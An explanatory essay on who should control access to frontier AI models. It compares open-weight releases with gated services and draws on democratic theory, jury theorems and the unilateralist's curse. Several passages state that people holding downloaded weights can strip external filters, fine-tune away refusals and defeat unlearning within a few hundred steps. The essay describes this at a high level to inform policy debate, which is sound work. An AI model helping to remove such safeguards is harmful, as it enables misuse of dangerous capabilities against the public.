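# Open access or expert control: how trust in collective human action shapes positions on access to powerful AI

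## Who can use a powerful AI model, and who decides

People disagree about who should be able to use, study and modify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Part of the disagreement is older than AI and concerns how far to trust large numbers of people to find and correct errors, and how far to leave dangerous knowledge to experts or the state.

Two releases in November 2026 show how much access to powerful AI models can differ. Early in the month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a website from which anyone can download AI models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone with enough hardware can now run it independently of Moonshot. On 9 November, the American company Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable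 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lacks those safeguards and organisations that want it must apply through a verification programme for security or biomedical work.

Both companies considered misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the model. In the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws, the published version succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore reduced the gain over K3 by about a sixth. Moonshot had to do this before release because it cannot control copies on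 other people's computers, whereas Anthropic can keep adjusting Fable's safeguards for as long as it offers the model.

### Weights, fine-tuning, safeguards and distillation

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Elizabeth Seger, then at the British think tank Demos, compared weights to an MP3 file, which is a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into music. For a model, the player is a program called inference code. Anyone with the weights and such a program can run the model and alter it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if its developer keeps them and lets others use the model only through a service.

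Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually to make it good at something specific, such as legal drafting or a minority language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, reports that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Fine-tuning takes relatively little data and computing power, so anyone who holds the weights can adapt the model for a small fraction of that cost.

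Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model from causing harm. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or add filters that screen questions and answers. These screening filters run on the developer's own computers. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, it set them to send queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5% of sessions and that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

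Someone who downloads a model can run it without these outer filters and can train away its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the training data resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that even the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

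Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires the other model's outputs, not its weights. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore gives competitors outputs they can train on, even if it keeps the weights secure.

### Degrees of access

Access to an AI model can range from fully closed to fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven. Five levels are enough to describe who controls a model.

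| Degree of access | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Trusted access | The developer; vetted users can test its behaviour with fewer safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer, user by user |
| Public service with safeguards | The developer; anyone can test its outward behaviour | The developer; customers too, if it offers fine-tuning | The developer | The developer, for one account or for everyone |
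| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Nobody, on private machines | Nobody |
| Full release with data and code | Anyone, including how the developer built it | Anyone; with enough computing power, they can also retrain it from the start | Nobody, on private machines | Nobody |

Outsiders have the least access to a model that its developer uses only internally. Solaiman points out that, at the extreme, only a small group knows the model exists, so no one else can ask for an audit. The developer's control depends on its security. In 2022 Stability AI meant to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked twelve days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it doubts that AI data centres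 could keep out the best-resourced attackers.

Under trusted access, the developer chooses who can use the model. In June 2026, Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Unapproved people can still get access, because an approved user can share a password or a screen. Solaiman also observes that this kind of access does little to spread power, since the developer still makes the critical decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes access tiers run by regulators, with users sorted by purpose: learning, exploration or frontier work.

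A developer that offers its model through a public service can screen queries, limit their number and block accounts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that users give up some privacy under this arrangement and that the model they rely on can change without notice. It adds that if the developer sells fine-tuning through its service, customers can override the safeguards of a closed model too, sometimes unintentionally. Governments can restrict access to such a model through its developer. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Anthropic has already had to pull Fable and Mythos models because of government directives.

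Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. Hugging Face can remove the model from its site, which stops many casual users, but copies elsewhere survive. The developer also can't make anyone install a correction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes a developer's risk management before an open release more important. In exchange, outsiders can examine the model itself instead of only sending it prompts, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this outside scrutiny as a form of oversight, but cautions that it works only if the people examining the model have the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

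People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because developers tend to withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. A full release, such as the language model GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI, includes the weights, code and data. Seger said on the Carnegie Council podcast that most of the harms of openness need only the weights, while many of the benefits also need the code and data. If so, releasing only the weights carries most of the risk of a full release but only some of the benefit. This argument fits researchers who want to know how a model came to behave as it does, but it applies less to a hospital or small firm that only wants to run a model cheaply and adapt it, since the weights and inference code are mostly enough for that.

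A model can also become more or less open over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it studied the risks. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first limited its Mythos models to bodies such as the US government, because of the models' ability to find security flaws, and then opened a version with safeguards to the public. A developer can easily widen access at any point but cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

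### Available is not the same as usable

Solaiman and colleagues argue that a developer's permission is only part of access, because people without money, hardware or skill may be unable to use a model even when it is available. They found that in early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even in compressed form. The chips cost about $25,000 each, so eight cost about $200,000, not including servers.

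Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven times larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Only about 104 billion are active at a time, but all of them normally have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, they would fill 35 such chips, worth about $875,000 at the same price. Heavier compression reduces the number of chips needed, and renting them lowers the upfront cost, but few people will run this model at home. Most will use it through a hosting company, which can monitor them much as Anthropic monitors users of Fable. Smaller open-weight models can run on a personal device.

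A closed model with a simple interface may make a capability available to more people than a published model file does, including people who intend harm. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working through his plan with ChatGPT, a closed model that anyone who can type can use.

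### Competence and trustworthiness

The open position is that powerful AI should be widely available because many people can find and counter its dangers. The control position is that experts or the state should decide who gets the most dangerous capabilities. Neither position has to cover every model, and most of the argument is about frontier models. A company's practice doesn't reliably show which position it holds, since it may keep its weights private to protect its revenue or publish them to win users from a rival. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's more cautious chief executive, Dario Amodei. Huang sells the chips that open models run on and Amodei sells access to closed models, but these commercial interests don't make either of them wrong.

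Both sides often conflate two questions. The first is who is competent enough to see what a capability could do, find the flaws and build a defence. The second is who can be trusted not to abuse the power that the capability gives.

People's views on whose judgement to trust do not always predict their views on access. Someone may accept that Anthropic's staff understand their model better than anyone else and still object to a private company choosing who may have it. Another person may think highly of the public's collective judgement and yet want restrictions, because one malicious person with the right tool could do great damage. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, which the Journal of Democracy published in December 2026, presents open weights as the means by which activists can fight authoritarianism. That argument is about power, and it would hold even if the activists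 were poor judges of technical risk.

Whether the public can be trusted with a model that anyone can download depends on the worst-intentioned person who has the skill and hardware to misuse it. Trust in a company or government depends on who runs it, who might run it later, and whether anyone can stop them. Seger called this a control problem on both sides. The best argument she had heard for corporate control was that three or four holders of an extremely dangerous model are easier to identify and regulate than thousands, but she was not sure she believed it.

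There are four candidates for this trust, and none is plainly best on both counts.

- **Individuals at large** bring numbers, varied knowledge and direct experience of where a model fails. They also include everyone who would misuse it.
- **Companies** know their own models best and can see how customers use them. Solaiman doubts that this is enough, since judging a model's effects on society takes many disciplines that one organisation rarely houses. Companies also profit from the decisions they make about access.
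- **Experts**, such as independent security researchers, biologists and auditors, may know more than the developer about a particular danger. But somebody has to choose them and let them in, and they seldom have the power to enforce what they recommend.
- **Governments** can compel the others, and they hold classified intelligence about threats that developers lack. They can also turn a powerful model on their own citizens or on other states.

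In practice, access arrangements involve a mix of companies, governments, experts and individuals. A company set the conditions for access to Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, and expert defenders got the model. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, a company made one decision and individuals at large have made the rest.

### Access in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are closed, and their developers have stronger ones they have not released. The best open-weight models are some months behind, and most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) noted in September in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The ranking changes quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared as a service on 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. Only Anthropic's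 Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top before. Seventeen days later, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with the much stronger Fable 5.2.

The split between countries complicates the question of who decides. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall writes that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control. The US government can order Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but neither it nor the Chinese government can withdraw the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

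## Whether many people judge better than a few experts

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether everyone should make political decisions or only the people who know most. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have also worked out when a group is more likely to be right than its individual members. The implications of both traditions for access to AI depend on the kind of knowledge a decision needs and on how the group combines its members' judgements.

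### Leaving decisions to those who know

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, they insist that nobody can teach it, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thought that ruling was a skill too, and that a city should give power to the few who had spent decades acquiring it. He also barred them from owning land or touching gold or silver, because he expected even skilled rulers to turn against the other citizens if they had wealth of their own.

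Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, doubted the public's judgment because people have little time and information. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that citizens respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to know directly. He wanted permanent bureaus of experts to establish the facts for officials but take no part in the decisions. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he gave up on the ideal of a citizen competent in all public affairs. He argued that insiders have to settle a problem, and that outsiders can at most support or oppose them when they fail. Outsiders therefore need signs they can read without expertise, such as a party's refusal to let anyone examine its claims. A member of the public could apply that test to an AI company without understanding its models.

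The philosopher Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016). A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and Brennan argues that most are either uninterested in politics or blindly partisan. He holds that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith, just as a defendant has a claim against an ignorant or biased jury. He therefore defends epistocracy, or rule weighted towards the informed, which could give extra votes to people who pass a test or give an expert council a veto over legislation. His principle applies to anyone who imposes a risky decision on others, so it counts against a careless developer who publishes a dangerous model as much as against an ignorant electorate.

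Epistocracy requires someone to identify the competent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, describes the philosopher David Estlund's objection. Estlund grants that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, and that those left out could rightly object to being ruled by those chosen. This objection is weaker for narrow technical questions than for politics as a whole, because it is easier to establish who can sequence a virus than who can govern well.

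### Knowledge spread across many people

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the knowledge an economy needs never exists all in one place. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and an estate agent knows of a passing opportunity. Such facts change quickly, and a central authority cannot collect them as statistics, because statistics group together things whose differences matter for the decision. People can still coordinate through prices. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

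Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command all the available scientific knowledge, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. Decisions about access to AI need both scientific knowledge and local knowledge of how people would use it. No regulator knows all the uses that clinics and repair shops could find for a model. Whether the model can guide someone through making a pathogen is closer to the scientific knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts. Prices also do little to limit that danger, because a developer who publishes a model does not pay for a stranger's misuse of it. Hayek had acknowledged this kind of problem a year earlier in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he cited factory smoke as a harm that prices do not reflect.

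Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made a similar argument about research. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They make little progress if each works alone with a share of the pieces, but if they work in sight of one another, each can respond to every piece the others place. Nobody directs them, and Polanyi calls the result "coordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives".

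This arrangement depends on open publication, but referees and senior scientists decide which work deserves attention. In a passage quoted by the audio journal Mars Hill Audio, Polanyi invokes "established scientific authority" when he asks scientists to resist political and religious interference. He supports letting researchers choose their own problems and see one another's results, but gives less support to letting untrained people decide which results are sound.

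Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people should ask how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than ask, as Plato did, who should rule. He expected everyone, including experts, to make mistakes. He thought science was objective because rival scientists test one another's claims in public, which works even when individual scientists are biased. People who could not have written a policy can also often see that it has failed. Jeremy Howard, who advocates open access to AI, appeals to the same tradition, which he identifies with the Enlightenment.

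Popper's argument favours letting outsiders examine powerful models and publish what they find. But he also wanted reforms to be small, so that people could see what had gone wrong and correct it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model does not meet that condition, because nobody can take them back.

John Dewey wrote *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) partly in answer to Lippmann, accepting much of his description of the public but drawing a different conclusion. Dewey wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of their own. He thought better public discussion would enable ordinary people to judge what technical findings meant for their common concerns, though he did not expect them to carry out the investigations themselves.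 He defined a public as everyone seriously affected by other people's dealings. By that definition, the public for a decision about an AI model includes people who will never use it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

None of these arguments shows how often a group would be right. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, answered this for a simple case in which a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Condorcet proved that a majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty.

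For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2. Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The same reasoning applies to a biased coin, where the less likely side may lead after a few tosses but the favoured side almost always leads after many. The table gives the result for three situations.

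| Number of voters | Each is right 60% of the time, independently | Each is right 40% of the time, independently | Each is right 60% of the time overall, but shared evidence sometimes misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

The theorem works in reverse when each voter is less than 50% likely to be right, as could happen on a technical question where the obvious answer is false. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and a majority vote of 101 people would be right much less often than a coin flip.

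The last column shows what happens when voters share their errors. In three quarters of cases, the evidence is good and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. In the remaining quarter, the evidence is misleading and the chance falls to 30%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right at most about 75% of the time, however many people vote, because adding voters does not make up for misleading evidence that they all share.

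Condorcet's two conditions are also hard to meet together. *Jury Theorems* explains that votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once, such as a witness they all heard. But in some of the resulting cases, the witness lied and most voters are wrong. The entry concludes that larger groups can be more reliable but even enormous ones are fallible. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists shared information sources and opinions that spread through discussion among the causes of dependence between votes. If every commentator on a new AI model relies on the same company's safety test, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test itself.

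The same limit applies to numerical estimates. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) discusses the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on around 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at an English fair. The median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more accurate as a group grows if its members tend to be competent, but that it generally does not become fully reliable when circumstances can mislead everyone. The people at the fair were familiar with farm animals and could see the ox. Few people have comparable experience of pathogens, and outsiders can't examine a model that its developer uses only internally.

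Whether to prefer a crowd or an expert therefore depends on how accurate each is. An expert who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than the table's group of 11 independent voters but less accurate than its group of 101. If shared evidence limits the crowd's accuracy to 75%, the expert is more accurate than a crowd of any size, unless the same evidence misleads the expert too. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) calculates that, without particular evidence that voters are competent, the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold. They become likely to hold if votes carry weights that correlate with knowledge. This is close to what Brennan proposes, though someone would still have to set the weights.

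### Whether diversity beats ability

The jury theorem is about choosing between given answers. Another theorem has been used to argue that many varied people are also better than a few experts at finding new answers, such as a repair for a software flaw. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly selected team beat a team of the individually best performers. They attributed this to the best performers' tendency to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

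Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. They arranged 2,000 points in a loop and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each problem solver was a set of three step lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5. It tried each step in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next member of the team continued from there. Teams of the nine best solvers reached an average value of 92.5, while teams of nine random solvers reached 94.8 and scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

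Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Romaniega (2023) illustrates with a small example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (the names are added here). There are four possible answers, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can improve the worst answer to the second-worst, and the second-best to the best. Bob can only improve the second-worst to the second-best, which Ann can't do. Ann does best on her own, but a second Ann would add nothing, while Ann and Bob together always reach the best answer. A third solver, Carl, can only improve the worst answer to the second-worst. He scores as well as Bob on average and differs from Ann, but he doesn't help her because she can already make that improvement.

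In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem adds little to its assumptions. They assume that no solver always succeeds alone and, once a gap in their conditions is filled, that all the solvers together always succeed. They also allow unlimited copies of each solver. In Thompson's illustration of the proof, which uses six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. The theorem compares these two groups, but a real employer never has to choose between them.

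Thompson also repeated the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, so she attributed the original result to randomness. Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that her mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he valued her point about randomness. Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that diversity did explain the result and that the dispute showed the need for better ways to measure it.

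Grim and colleagues' work is more useful for deciding when to rely on a crowd. They point out that the values in the original simulation are pure noise, so a solver that does best on one loop is lucky rather than expert and is likely to do badly on the next. When they made neighbouring points more alike, skill carried over from one problem to another and teams of the best performers won. Random teams won again when solvers could draw on a wider range of step lengths. When team members searched at the same time instead of in turn, mixed teams of experts and non-experts did particularly well. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, however, concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

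*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) describes how political theorists have used the theorem to defend democracy against epistocracy. Romaniega disputes this use. Two of the assumptions he sets out matter especially for AI, namely that all solvers agree on which answers are better and that no solver ever makes an answer worse. These assumptions roughly fit a software project whose maintainers can reject bad repairs, but not the release of a dangerous model, because the theorem has no equivalent of a person who uses the model for an attack.

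### When one person can act for everyone

Condorcet's voters and Galton's fairgoers had no power to act on their own opinions, but a developer with a finished model does. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which each of several people can take a step that affects all the others. Even if everyone means well, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin. Many other people could have released rabbits in Australia and had not, but in 1859 he imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm.

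Suppose eleven developers each hold a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all eleven judge correctly is 0.9^11, or about 31%. If any developer may release the model alone, the chance of release is about 69%. Under majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

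The opposite error matters too. The next table assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

| Who must approve a release | Chance that a dangerous model comes out | Chance that a safe model is held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 69% | Almost zero |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All eleven | Almost zero | 69% |

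The developers are equally competent in every row, and only the decision rule differs. Requiring unanimity reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A licensing system that gave each of several agencies a veto would tend to block safe models for the same reason.

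The majority in this example even beats a single expert with a 1% error rate, but this depends on the developers making errors independently. If all eleven rely on the same flawed safety test and make the same mistake, the chance of a dangerous release is 10% under every rule. Differences in how careful the developers are matter less under majority vote. If one of the eleven has a 50% chance of misjudging the danger, the chance of release rises from 69% to 83% when anyone may act alone, but only from 0.03% to 0.09% under majority vote.

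Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to approach the truth, while its highest estimate tends to move further above it. When anyone may release a model, whether it is released depends on the highest estimate of the release's value.

They propose several remedies. People can share their information before anyone acts. Where they can't, each can demand stronger evidence than if they were deciding alone, by asking whether the step would still look good if everybody else had judged it harmful. They can also defer to a law, a custom or a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year.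 National laws may not be enough, however, because the country most optimistic about a technology can still allow it.

A vote also requires someone to decide who takes part. Limiting it to those able to release a model would favour release, since people who thought the technology too dangerous may never have built one. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone affected, which is close to Dewey's idea of a public. Citizens' assemblies are one way to attempt this on a smaller scale. Majority judgments can also contradict each other, as Dietrich and List show with three experts judging linked claims about climate. In a vote on AI, a majority might agree that a model can help make pathogens, and a majority might agree that any model with this ability is too dangerous to release, yet a majority might still judge this model safe enough to release.

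The most serious objection to restraining individuals comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They concede that much progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. They reply that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse happened to bring them closer to the right amount of independent action. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, answers that pressure to conform is still strong and that another reason to defer would slow progress. But it makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it argues that people already understand the danger.

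One reader of that essay suggested that people should think unilaterally and act multilaterally. This keeps most of what Popper and Polanyi valued, since everyone remains free to investigate, criticise and publish dissenting views. It restrains only action, and the case for restraint is strongest when an action could cause great harm and cannot be reversed.

How far to trust a group therefore depends on its decision rule as well as its members. Someone can strongly trust the collective judgement of AI developers and still oppose letting each of them release a dangerous model alone, because under that rule the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. People who defend letting each developer decide need a further argument, for example that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, or that nobody can be trusted with the power to forbid a release.

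## The case for open access

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit AI research group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that the power to forbid a model's release may be more dangerous than the model. He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and also suggested licensing, under which nobody may release a model, or perhaps even build one, without official permission. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) warned that such rules would concentrate power and could undo the gains of the Enlightenment.

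### Howard's argument against licensing

Howard considers two possible futures. If AI progress stalls, ordinary liability law can deal with misuse, and licensing would at worst protect established companies from competition. If AI becomes the most powerful technology people have ever had, he thinks licensing would make it more dangerous, for these reasons:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can build a computer that nobody could use for blackmail.
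2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself. The public gets a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, that the company controls.
3. People with full access have far more power than people who use the service. They can alter the weights, study the model's inner workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.
4. Everyone who wants money or power then tries to get full access. Governments and large companies can train their own model, which Howard priced at about $100 million. Others can steal the weights, bribe someone who has them, or seek a position in the companies and agencies that control them.
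5. Power ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while law-abiding people have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. Howard expects this to end in violence or subjection, as he thinks large differences in power have before.

Howard adds that licensing could work only with extreme surveillance. Volunteers could train a model together over the internet on the graphics chips in their gaming computers, so officials would have to monitor private machines. He quotes Yo Shavit, one of the white paper's authors, who had called such monitoring ethically unacceptable.

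The claim about general-purpose models is correct, but it matters less if regulators don't demand a guarantee of safety. Regulators approve cars and medicines that sometimes kill people, and they could ask whether a model adds more than a tolerable amount of risk. A developer can also try to remove one dangerous ability. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills and had limited success.

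Some people who worry about AI catastrophe share Howard's concern about unequal access. *Model access for third-parties* warns that lab employees may get increasingly better access than outside safety researchers and auditors, and calls closing this gap a top priority for the field.

Howard's account of how others get access is less convincing. If weights are as easy to copy as he suggests, they should spread widely and power should not stay concentrated, but if companies can protect them, criminals won't get them. His argument requires weights to leak to people willing to steal or pay for them and to hardly anyone else. That is possible, but no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025. Building a rival model has also become more expensive. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, now puts the full cost of training a frontier model in the billions.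 Howard had allowed for rising costs and thought hundreds of companies could still pay. Higher costs also make theft more attractive.

Publishing the weights would not make everyone equal either. Psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier lab could, because that takes enormous computing power. He still thinks ownership matters, and compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and those who can only rent it from a company to serfs.

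### Rules on use instead of development

Howard would regulate what people do with models. A company that put a model into a medical product would have to meet the rules for high-risk applications. Someone who used a model for fraud would be liable for the fraud, but the developer would be liable only if it had been negligent or had directly contributed. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. Developers would also publish information about how they built their models, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

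Liability deters people who have something to lose and expect to be caught. It does little to deter an anonymous attacker abroad, and no court award could make up for the harm of a pandemic. For the worst dangers, Howard proposes protecting the things an attacker would need. For example, if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, governments should secure those printers. He expects AI to help find such weak points, because an AI must be able to identify a weakness to exploit it. He concedes that securing every printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers.

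The AI commentator Zvi objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. This follows only if securing printers, networks and laboratories isn't enough to deal with those risks. Even if it would be enough eventually, replacing vulnerable equipment takes much longer than publishing a model, which a developer can do in an afternoon.

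### Education, the vote and weapons

Howard bases his alternative on a claim about history. Most societies, he writes, once restricted education and power to an elite for the sake of safety, until Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone had them. Elites often predicted trouble. In 1807 the British politician Davies Giddy told Parliament that schooling the poor would teach them to despise their lot and enable them to read seditious pamphlets. Howard thinks such fears proved wrong and that people should now take the same risk with AI. He also cites research on "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster.

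This history is a good reason to distrust warnings from people who benefit from keeping others out. It does not show that every such warning is false, because Howard picks two cases where wider access turned out well. Countries that gave everyone schooling and the vote continued to restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens.

Having a vote is also very different from having access to a model, because a voter has only a tiny share in a joint decision, while someone who holds a model's weights can act without anyone's agreement. Extending the principle of the vote to AI would mean giving the public a say over which models developers release, and the public might oppose releasing them.

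Education is a closer comparison because it gives people abilities they can use on their own. Universities have taught chemistry and microbiology to millions of students, and very few have used that knowledge to kill. But becoming a microbiologist takes years, mostly spent among teachers and colleagues who might notice a student's intentions. A model that supplied the same expertise on request would remove both the delay and the people who might notice. That could matter a great deal for making a pathogen, though it hardly matters for translation or tutoring, where wider access to AI does resemble wider access to schooling. By Howard's own account, nobody can release a general-purpose model for the good uses alone.

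### Open-source software

Howard also cites a more recent precedent, open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. He writes that most websites now run on open-source programs such as the operating system Linux and the web server Apache, though many people once thought the idea crazy. He objects to the white paper's use of "proliferation", a word from nuclear policy, for what people normally call sharing software.

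Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opens with the same precedent. The letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined after first abstaining. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, but their arguments don't depend on that.

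The letter's signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own. They say competition then lowers prices, and customers can keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Their main safety argument is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power for researchers and startups. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

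Some of these arguments hold even if the most capable models aren't published. The letter recommends reserving frontier-scale AI for the problems that need it and using cheaper models for everything else, so a hospital could get most of the economic benefits from an open model somewhat behind the frontier. This means OpenAI and Google can sign such a letter while keeping their best models closed.

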